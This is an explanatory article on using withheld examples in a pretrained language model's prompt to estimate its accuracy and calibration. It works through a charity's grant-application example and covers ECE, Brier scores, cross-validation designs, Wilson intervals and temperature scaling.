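# Estimating a pretrained model's accuracy from withheld examples in its prompt

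## What is a withheld-case test, and what does it measure?

A withheld-case test estimates how often an AI model will be right on a particular task, using past cases whose outcomes the user already knows. Suppose a charity has sent out 40 grant applications and has a short description of each, along with a record of whether the funder paid. It wants to predict the outcome of its next application. It pastes 20 of the old descriptions and their outcomes into a language model's prompt, then has the model predict the outcomes of the other 20 from their descriptions alone. The model gets 15 of those 20 right, or 75%. If the new application is much like the old ones, 75% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the model will be right about it.

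The 20 applications with outcomes are the shown cases, the 20 without are the withheld cases, and the application about to go out is the new case. Researchers have no settled name for this kind of test. Its accuracy estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample. The estimate applies to the new case only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, would not change their joint probability.

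### The model and its prompt

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. A model with only this training is a base model. Most developers then do post-training, which is any later training that changes the weights. Two common forms are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The chat assistants most people use are post-trained.

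The charity instead takes a pretrained model, leaves its weights alone and changes only the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. From the 20 applications shown, the model might work out, for example, that this funder rarely pays for salaries. The 75% therefore applies to a particular combination of model, wording and shown applications, and changing any of them could change it.

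### Four quantities

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Confidence is the probability that a given prediction is correct. The charity could take it from the model's token probabilities (for example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9), ask the model to write a percentage, or use the 75% accuracy from the test.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the predictions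 that prove right. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish absolute confidence, which should match real frequencies, from relative confidence, which only has to rank the predictions correctly.

Suppose the charity also noted the model's token probabilities on the 20 withheld cases. Ten predictions had 90% confidence, and all ten were right. The other ten had 60% confidence, and five were right. In its simplest form, the test would instead give every prediction the same 75% confidence, since 15 of the 20 were right.

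The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of predictions in bin $m$.

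- Graded: (10/20) × |1.00 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10
- Flat: (20/20) × |0.75 − 0.75| = 0

So the flat 75% wins, though it has to: the charity computed it from these same 20 cases. The Brier score gives a different verdict. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which here is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

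$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

- Graded: [10 × (0.9 − 1)² + 5 × (0.6 − 1)² + 5 × (0.6 − 0)²] / 20 = 0.135
- Flat: [15 × (0.75 − 1)² + 5 × (0.75 − 0)²] / 20 = 0.1875

The graded confidences score better because they separate the ten safe predictions from the ten doubtful ones, and the Brier score depends on this separation, called discrimination, as well as on calibration. Researchers measure discrimination alone with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

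- Graded: of 75 right–wrong pairs, 50 are in the right order and 25 are ties, so (50 + 12.5) / 75 = 0.83
- Flat: all 75 pairs are ties, so 37.5 / 75 = 0.50, which is chance

A withheld-case test measures accuracy directly. The result can be a well-calibrated confidence, but it is the same for every new case. Distinguishing cases the model is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong requires another source of information, usually the model's own probabilities.

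### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

The test is needed because those probabilities aren't reliable on every task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 post-trained models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every answer wouldn't fix this, because the size and even the direction of the error depended on how hard the questions were. The models were mostly underconfident on school-level science questions. In the hardest part of another test, which was to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, while the chance of success based on life tables was 9.6%. The charity doesn't know whether predicting its funder is hard or easy for the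 model, so it doesn't know which way to correct the model's probabilities.

Developers' documents don't help much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Even if a developer published a figure, it would apply to the developer's benchmark, not the charity's files.

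A model's token probabilities can also be well calibrated when the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse. Which one to trust depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

### What training does to calibration

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 produced on question answering were not well calibrated.

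Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported much better calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with the options lettered so that each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But the format mattered a lot. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

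The same team briefly checked an RLHF version of their models, and it looked badly overconfident. They divided the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by 2.5, an adjustment called temperature scaling, and calibration largely recovered on three tests. With two possible answers, this adjustment lowers a probability of 95% to about 76%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the pattern widely known. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Other tests from that year gave mixed results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96 on medical licensing questions, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar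 probability. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the blogger dynomight had GPT-4 state probabilities for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. Events that GPT-4 gave an 80% chance happened only about 60–75% of the time, although it was well calibrated on sports questions.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a base model would be calibrated even though nobody trained it to be. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it gives its top answer 70% probability. It could then lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from that answer on all such questions. Pretraining should find improvements that easy, so the mismatch should not remain afterwards. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective and gives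 no such guarantee. The argument also requires the model's answer to be roughly predictable to the model before it starts writing, so it does not hold for chain-of-thought, where the model reasons step by step first.

The team tested this in over 650 experiments. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Many post-trained models were not, and chain-of-thought made even base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. In one family of models with a common ancestor, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between answers clearly damaged it. Some steps of the theory are proved and others rest only on plausible assumptions, but the experiments fit it well.

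Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They ran the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models on MMLU and measured confidence using the token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
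| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The post-trained models were tested in the usual chat format, but that format accounts for only a small part of the rise in ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted all four options and used bins of equal width, so these values are not comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who counted only the model's top answer and put equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

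The researchers also asked the models to state a percentage, and the base models did badly at this too, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52. The test was harsh because it presented all four options in turn, so three in four were wrong, and a model that tends to agree with any option it is shown will score terribly. Still, the result suggests that the good calibration of base models is in their token probabilities and doesn't carry over to the numbers they write.

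Post-training does not inevitably produce poor calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, models marketed for reasoning, all of them post-trained, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

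Using a base model would not solve the charity's problem either. The explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues covers questions that resemble the training data, and a private file of grant applications may not. A base model may still give steadier answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the rewording of a question than the base version. With a chat model in particular, the charity should word the new case exactly as it worded the withheld ones.

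### Where the idea comes from

The test comes from cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and usually repeats this with different parts left out. Each repeat requires fitting the model again. With a language model, showing cases in the prompt takes the place of fitting, so a repeat requires only a new prompt.

Few-shot prompting, the practice of putting a handful of solved examples in the prompt, made it possible to test a pretrained model on withheld cases. The practice became widely known through work on GPT-3 by Brown and colleagues in 2020. The examples were used only to improve the model's answers. In 2024, Jang and colleagues took a step towards using them as a check. They removed each example from the prompt in turn, had the model predict its label, and used the results to correct a bias towards certain labels.

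Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, call the examples in a prompt a "latent validation set". A validation set is data that a developer keeps back from training to score a model. A language model reads from left to right, so when it reaches the seventh example, it has read six outcomes but not the seventh. Its probabilities at that point are a prediction of a withheld case, and one pass through the prompt gives such a prediction for every example. Dhar and colleagues trained a small separate model to turn these predictions into a confidence for the new case.

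The language models in their experiments were post-trained and had frozen weights, as in most experiments on this kind of test. There are fewer results for pure base models. Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied base models, but they measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on standard benchmarks, not whether a score on withheld cases predicts accuracy on new ones.

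## How is the test run, and how many withheld cases does it need?

The charity can show each of its 40 past applications to the model or withhold it. How it divides them determines what the score measures, how many model calls the test needs, and how precise the result is. There are three main designs.

### A fixed split

The charity's original test used a fixed split:

1. Shuffle the 40 applications and take the first 20 as the shown cases.
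2. Write one prompt with those 20 descriptions and their outcomes, in a fixed order.
3. For each withheld case, start a fresh call with this prompt, add the description of that one case and record the model's prediction.
4. Divide the number of right predictions by 20.

This takes 20 calls. The charity can use the same prompt for its new application, so the score applies directly to the predictor it will use. The drawback is that the model never learns from half of the data.

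If the charity puts all 40 cases into the prompt for the new application, it will be using a predictor it hasn't scored, because the test showed the model only 20. Dhar and colleagues found that accuracy typically rises with the number of examples, so 75% would probably be a slight underestimate. Calibration was less predictable, and on one of their tasks it got worse with more examples even though accuracy was stable. The charity therefore can't assume that the model's probabilities are as reliable with 40 cases as with 20.

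### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out uses every application both as a shown case and as a withheld case:

1. Take application 1 out of the 40.
2. Write a prompt with the other 39 and their outcomes, add the description of application 1 and record the prediction.
3. Put application 1 back and do the same for each of the others.
4. Divide the number of right predictions by 40.

This takes 40 calls with long prompts. The model reads 1,600 descriptions in total, compared with 420 for the fixed split. In return, the charity gets twice as many scored predictions, each made with 39 cases in the prompt. It can then show all 40 cases when it predicts the new application, only one more than in the test. However, the score is an average over 40 slightly different prompts, none of which is the prompt the charity will use.

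Statisticians often save time with K-fold cross-validation, which withholds a group of cases at a time, so ten groups need only ten fits. Grouping cases saves little with a language model, because 40 withheld cases still need 40 predictions.

Leave-one-out can also underestimate accuracy when there are only two outcomes, because withholding a case makes its outcome less common among the cases that remain. Suppose the funder paid exactly 20 of the 40 applications. Withholding a paid one leaves 19 paid and 20 refused, so a predictor that always picks the more common outcome would predict "refused". If a refused one were withheld, it would predict "paid". It would be wrong all 40 times, although its real accuracy is about 50%. Language models have a milder form of this bias. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that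 they lean towards the most common label in the prompt. With 39 cases shown, this should usually lower the score only slightly.

### A single pass

The cheapest design takes all the predictions from one pass through the prompt:

1. Shuffle the 40 applications and write all of them, with their outcomes, into one prompt.
2. Run the model over the prompt once. Just before each outcome, read off the probabilities the model gives to "paid" and "refused".
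3. Count a prediction as right if the actual outcome had the higher probability.
4. Average over the positions.

The test takes one call if the charity can see the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which many commercial services don't provide. Dhar and colleagues tested only one proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because these services expose so few probabilities. Without them, the charity would need 40 separate calls, adding one case to the prompt each time. Outcomes that are several tokens long, or that begin with the same token, also require extra passes.

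A single pass produces 40 predictions, each made with a different number of shown cases, from none for the first to 39 for the last. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time over the first ten positions, 70% over the next ten and 80% over the last 20. The average is 72.5%, but the charity will be predicting its new application with 40 shown cases, so 80% is a better estimate of the model's accuracy. The charity could score only the last 20 positions, but that would bring it back to 20 predictions. Dhar and colleagues also used a variant in which the model predicts each example from about half of the others, chosen at random. Every prediction then has the same amount of context, but each needs its own call to the model.

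Scoring forecasts in sequence is much older than language models. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) set out the prequential approach, short for "predictive sequential", in which a forecaster predicts each outcome from the earlier ones, sees the answer, and moves on to the next. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives two main differences from cross-validation. The forecaster never uses the future to predict the past, and predicts each outcome exactly once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, applications 3 and 7 each help to predict the other, but in a single pass, only whichever comes first helps to predict the other. *Prequential Analysis* argues that this makes the assessment more reliable, even for data with no natural order.

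The same approach can score the probabilities as well as the predictions. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of $p$, the loss for that prediction is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.2 gives 2.32 bits. A model that always gave 50% would have a total loss of 40 bits over the 40 applications, and a lower total means better predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats this total as the information content of the outcomes for a given learning method. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes it as the area under the curve of each prediction's loss against the number of earlier cases. The charity could draw the same curve, averaged over several random orders because a single one would be very noisy. If the loss is still falling at the fortieth application, collecting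 more past cases would probably help.

| Design | Scored predictions | Model calls | Shown cases behind each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 20 | 20 | The same 20 |
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 40 | 39, a different set each time |
| Single pass | 40 | 1 with access to prompt probabilities, otherwise 40 | From 0 to 39 |

The fixed split is the easiest to interpret for a charity that wants to know how one specific prompt will perform. Leave-one-out makes more sense when there are few past cases.

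### One call for each withheld case

Putting all 20 withheld descriptions in one prompt would be quicker, but it wouldn't match how the model will be used, because the new application will come on its own. The model would have its first six answers in context when it answered the seventh case. If it wrongly inferred early on that this funder dislikes capital projects, it could repeat the mistake for the rest of the list. Its answers might also shift toward a plausible balance between "paid" and "refused".

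Shared mistakes also make the sample smaller than it looks. If any two errors in a group of $m$ predictions have a correlation of $\rho$, the group carries about as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent predictions. With 20 predictions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about seven.

Testing several withheld cases in one call is reasonable if the new cases will also share a call. In *SMITE*, Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025) had models predict people's incomes and reoffending in batches, because they wanted the predictions within each batch to be fair to men and women. They chose the examples for each prompt by having the model predict a whole batch of withheld cases in one call, so their test matched the way they would use the model.

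### Withheld examples that don't measure accuracy

Some researchers withhold examples from a prompt for other reasons. Their methods look much like a withheld-case test, but the results are not estimates of accuracy.

Jang and colleagues wanted to correct a model's bias towards certain labels. In one of their demonstrations, GPT-J sorted news articles into four topics after reading four examples, one labelled with each topic. But most of the example articles had something to do with business, and the model gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 on a balanced test set. The method removes each example in turn and has the model predict its label from the others. It then does the same with the words of the removed example in random order. Jang and colleagues average these distributions into what they call a semantic prior:

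$$\bar P(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(\lambda P_i(y)+(1-\lambda)P_{R(i)}(y)\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the number of examples, $P_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ when it is withheld, $P_{R(i)}$ is the prediction for its scrambled version, and $\lambda$, usually 0.5, sets the balance between the two. For a new case, the method divides the model's probability for each label by the semantic prior and picks the label with the highest result.

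Suppose the charity's model gives "paid" an average probability of 0.6 on the withheld examples and a probability of 0.55 on the new application. Dividing each label's probability on the new application by its average gives 0.55 / 0.6 = 0.92 for "paid" and 0.45 / 0.4 = 1.13 for "refused", so the corrected prediction is "refused". With GPT-J, the method raised the average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.48 to 0.60 over 27 datasets.

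This calculation doesn't check whether the model's predictions for withheld examples were right. The average could be the same whether the model classified every paid and refused application correctly or got them all wrong. But the predictions $P_i$ are the ones used in leave-one-out, so anyone who runs the method could compare them with the known labels and estimate accuracy without any more calls.

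Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *D.Va*, use a withheld example to decide which examples to show. For each new case, their method finds the 30 most similar past cases and withholds the closest one as a stand-in for the new case. It then tries each of the other 29 as the only example in the prompt and measures the loss on the stand-in's known answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_v=-\log P(y_v\mid d,x_v)$$

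where $d$ is the candidate example and $x_v$ and $y_v$ are the stand-in's description and answer. A low loss suggests that $d$ is helpful for cases of this kind. Since the stand-in is not identical to the new case $x_t$, the method adds a correction for how predictable the model finds each description:

$$\mathrm{Score}(d,x_t)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_v+\lambda\left(-\log\frac{P(x_t\mid d)}{P(x_v\mid d)}\right)$$

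Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 and put the eight lowest-scoring examples in the prompt. One withheld case gives almost no information about accuracy, but it can still be used to rank the candidates. On eight classification datasets, Llama 3.1 (8B) averaged 64.9% with randomly chosen examples, 72.3% with the most similar ones and 75.4% with examples chosen by D.Va.

Those differences are large enough to matter for a withheld-case test. If the charity plans to choose the shown cases separately for each new application, that selection is part of the predictor, so the charity has to repeat it for every withheld case, excluding that case from the pool. A score from randomly chosen examples would not apply to this predictor.

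### Checking what the score depends on

The charity can't tell from a score of 75% whether the model learned anything from the outcomes in the prompt. To find out, it can keep the same 20 shown descriptions, shuffle the outcomes among them, and rerun the test on the same withheld cases. It should try several shuffles, since any one of them will leave some descriptions with the correct outcome. If the score falls a lot, the model was using the link between descriptions and outcomes.

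On some tasks, accuracy falls surprisingly little when the examples have random labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this on base versions of Llama 3.1 and reported the results in a post on the forum LessWrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 points over a prompt with no examples. On Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a point of accuracy with several correctly labelled ones.

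Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to at most about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. Random labels therefore gave roughly three-fifths of the improvement that correct labels did. On a fourth dataset, Gender, the model did significantly worse with randomly labelled examples than with none.

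A likely explanation is that the models could already largely do these tasks, and the examples mainly showed them what kind of answer to give. According to Jang and colleagues, earlier studies disagree on this. Some found that random labels barely reduce accuracy, while others found that larger models do learn new links between inputs and labels. A model would have to learn a funder's private preferences from the prompt, or guess them from general knowledge of what gets funded.

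If the charity's score stays at 75% after shuffling, it is still a fair estimate of how often the model is right. But the lack of change would suggest that the model is relying on general knowledge, and that showing it more past cases won't help much. With 20 withheld cases, the comparison can only detect big differences. A fall from 15 right to 12 could easily be due to chance.

The charity should also work out how many outcomes it could predict correctly without a model. If the funder refused 15 of the 20 withheld applications, always predicting "refused" would get 15 right too. The 75% would still be a fair estimate of the model's accuracy, but the model would have done no better than making the same prediction every time.

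### How precise is the score?

If the withheld cases are a fair sample of the cases the charity cares about, and the model makes each prediction in a separate call, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. The score of 15 out of 20 could easily have come from a model whose true accuracy is 65% or 85%.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. For a score of $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, it is

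$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the charity repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval works better on small samples than the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors", which can run past 100%.

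A Bayesian calculation gives a single number instead. Suppose the charity starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After $r$ right answers out of $n$, the average of its updated beliefs, or posterior mean, is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

For 15 correct predictions out of 20, this is 16/22, or about 0.73. Under these assumptions, it is also the probability that the next prediction will be right.

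| Right / withheld | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.89 | 0.73 |
| 30 / 40 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.86 | 0.74 |
| 75 / 100 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.75 |
| 150 / 200 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.75 |

The posterior mean hardly changes as the sample grows, but the interval narrows a lot. Twenty cases can therefore provide a usable guess about the next application, but they are too few to tell whether the model's accuracy is barely above 50% or almost 90%.

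How many cases the charity needs depends on the decision it is making. For a margin of $h$ on either side, the required number is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

At 75% accuracy, a margin of ten points takes about 72 withheld cases and a margin of five points takes about 288. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. But 20 cases are enough for some purposes. If the two outcomes are equally common, guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would let the charity be fairly confident that the model is doing better than guessing.

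### Why leave-one-out is less precise than it looks

Leave-one-out would give the charity 40 scored predictions, but they are not independent, so they may not justify the narrower interval in the second row of the table. Any two of their prompts share 38 cases. If the charity recorded one outcome wrongly, the error appears in 39 of the 40 prompts and can mislead the model about every similar application.

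A little algebra shows how much damage this can do. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each error and $\gamma$ the covariance between any two of them. The true variance of the leave-one-out score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+(n-1)\gamma}{n}$$

The usual formula divides the variance of the observed errors by $n$. On average it gives $(\sigma^2-\gamma)/n$, which is too small by exactly $\gamma$. With $n=40$ and 75% accuracy, $\sigma^2$ is 0.1875. If $\gamma$ is 0.005, a correlation of less than 0.03, the true standard error is 9.8 percentage points, but the usual formula gives 6.8.

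The charity can't fix this by estimating $\gamma$ from the same 40 results, because their spread gives an estimate only of the difference $\sigma^2-\gamma$. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. They also confirmed in numerical experiments that simple formulas may grossly underestimate it.

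In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) measured the effect in a deliberately difficult example. They simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features each, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression. The standard 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. They propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance more accurately and gave roughly correct coverage in many of their examples, but it requires many more model fits, or in the charity's case, many more calls.

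Bates and colleagues also asked what cross-validation estimates. A user would want the error of the model fitted to their own data, but for ordinary linear regression, the team proved that cross-validation better estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets from the same source. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data, while the true error of the fitted line depends only on its coefficients. In the standard linear model, the residuals and coefficients are independent once the input values are fixed. So if the user gets an unusually good line by luck, the cross-validation score will not reflect it.

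No such proof exists for examples in a prompt, but the distinction still applies. A leave-one-out score of 75% estimates how accurate the model tends to be with about 39 of this funder's past cases in its prompt. The charity's final prompt could do somewhat better or worse, depending on which cases it contains and their order.

A fixed split scores a particular prompt, but with fewer cases. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, compared a fixed split with averaging over many random splits, using conventional statistical models whose true error they could check. When the test set was small, the average came closer to the true error of one particular model than that model's own test score did. The model's own score was more accurate when the test set was large and the training set small.

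They then combined the two. In the simpler version, the estimate is a weighted average of the model's own score $\hat e_0$ and the average over all splits $\hat\mu$:

$$\frac{\hat e_0/\hat\sigma_0^2+\hat\mu/\hat\tau^2}{1/\hat\sigma_0^2+1/\hat\tau^2}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the model's own score, and $\hat\tau^2$ is the variance of true performance across splits. Suppose the charity's prompt scored 75% on 20 cases, with a standard error of 9.7 points. Prompts built from other random splits averaged 70%, and their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points. The combined estimate is 71%, much closer to the average than to the prompt's own score, because 20 cases are weak evidence that this prompt is better than average.

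In simulations, the combined estimates were never worse than the better of the two simple ones. On real bike-rental data, with 80 training cases and 220 test cases, they reduced the average estimation error by about 5%. That is a modest gain for 40 extra splits, which would require another 800 calls from the charity. Nobody appears to have tested the method on prompts.

### Choosing the best prompt inflates its score

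Pan and colleagues warn that people who use a single split might be tempted to report only a favourable one. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one can do the same by accident.

Suppose the charity writes ten prompts, each of which is truly 75% accurate, and scores each on its own 20 withheld cases. Some will do better than others by luck. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one prompt gets $k$ or fewer right, the best of the ten gets on average

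$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}\bigl(1-F(k-1)^{10}\bigr)\approx 17.8$$

right out of 20, or 89%. There is a 62% chance that at least one prompt gets 18 or more right. The charity would think that it had found an excellent prompt, and the prompt would go on being right 75% of the time. With 200 withheld cases for each prompt, the best score would average about 80%.

In practice, the charity would score all ten prompts on the same 20 cases. The prompts would tend to fail on the same difficult applications, so their scores would be correlated and the winning score would be less inflated. Some of the winner's lead may also be real if the prompts differ in quality, but the charity can't tell from the winning score how much is luck.

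Choosing a prompt this way is fine. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating one model's error, and the same should be true of prompts. But treating the winning score as an estimate of accuracy is a mistake. The same problem arises with methods that search for good examples. SMITE keeps the set of examples with the lowest error on its withheld batch, and Chhikara and colleagues sensibly measured the final accuracy on 1,000 separate cases.

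The usual solution is to choose the prompt with some withheld cases and score it with others. The charity could show 20 cases in the prompt, use ten to choose and use ten to score. Eight right out of ten would give an interval of 0.49 to 0.94, which is too wide to be much use. With only 40 past cases, the charity would do better to write one sensible prompt before looking at any results, and score that.

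### Estimating accuracy without known outcomes

Known outcomes are often expensive to collect, so some researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without them. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023), Fu, Ye and colleagues trained a small separate model to estimate a language model's accuracy on a new task from the language model's confidence alone.

Fu and colleagues first ran the language model on many tasks with known answers. For each task and prompt, they summarised the model's confidence scores as a list of percentiles. They then trained a small model to predict accuracy from these percentiles. For a new task, the method required a few solved examples for the prompt and a large set of cases without answers. They tested it with two OPT and two LLaMA models, all now several generations old, on three collections of question-answering tasks, making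 12 settings in all.

On average, the estimate was as good as one from scoring 40 labelled cases. In 10 of the 12 settings, it was at least as good as scoring 16 cases, and in the best two it matched scoring 128. When the model's true accuracy is 75%, scoring 40 cases gives an estimate that is off by about five and a half percentage points on average.

The method was less reliable than the average suggests. For the larger LLaMA model on one collection of multiple-choice questions, every version of it was off by about 11 points on average, while averaging the language model's own confidence gave an error of 8.6 points. The estimates were also a poor guide for choosing between prompts. The prompt with the highest estimated accuracy achieved, on average, only 15.6% of the improvement that the best available prompt would have given.

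Fu and colleagues' approach suits an organisation with plenty of labelled data from other tasks and many unlabelled cases from the new one. In their best setting, the average error fell from 3.9 points with 200 unlabelled cases to 2.6 with 1,000. The charity has neither kind of data, but it has 40 applications with known outcomes, and the label-free estimate was only about as accurate as one from that many labelled cases.

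## How is the measured error turned into a confidence, and how well does that work?

The charity's model was right on 15 of its 20 withheld cases, or 75%. The charity now needs a confidence for the model's prediction on its new application. It can use the 75% directly, or it can use the withheld cases to correct the probability the model gives for that application. The correction can range from one fitted number to a second neural network.

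### One confidence for every case

The simplest rule gives every new prediction a confidence of 75%. It works with any model because it needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

The rule can be calibrated on average, but its lack of discrimination limits how good its Brier score can be. If a model is right with probability $p$ and the charity always states $p$, the expected Brier score is

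$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

which for 75% is the 0.1875 calculated earlier. No other constant does better.

The charity can improve on this a little by keeping a separate record for each answer, still without using any probabilities. Suppose the model predicted "paid" for eight of the withheld cases and was right five times, and predicted "refused" for the other 12 and was right ten times. Its next "paid" would get a confidence of 5/8, or 63%, and its next "refused" would get 10/12, or 83%. On these 20 cases, the Brier score falls to 0.177. Part of that gain is not real, because the charity computed both rates from the same cases it then scored, and eight cases is a very small sample.

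### Temperature scaling

If a model gives one prediction a probability of 0.95 and another 0.60, the first may well be safer even if both numbers are too high. Temperature scaling keeps this ordering and corrects the overall level. With two possible outcomes, it converts the model's probability $p$ into log-odds, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts back:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{T}\right),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

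A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The charity picks the temperature that would have given the lowest total log loss on its withheld cases. The log loss for a case is $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

Suppose the model gave its answer a probability of 0.95 on all 20 withheld cases and was right on 15. The loss is lowest when the corrected probability is 0.75, so

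$$T=\frac{\mathrm{logit}(0.95)}{\mathrm{logit}(0.75)}=\frac{2.94}{1.10}\approx 2.7$$

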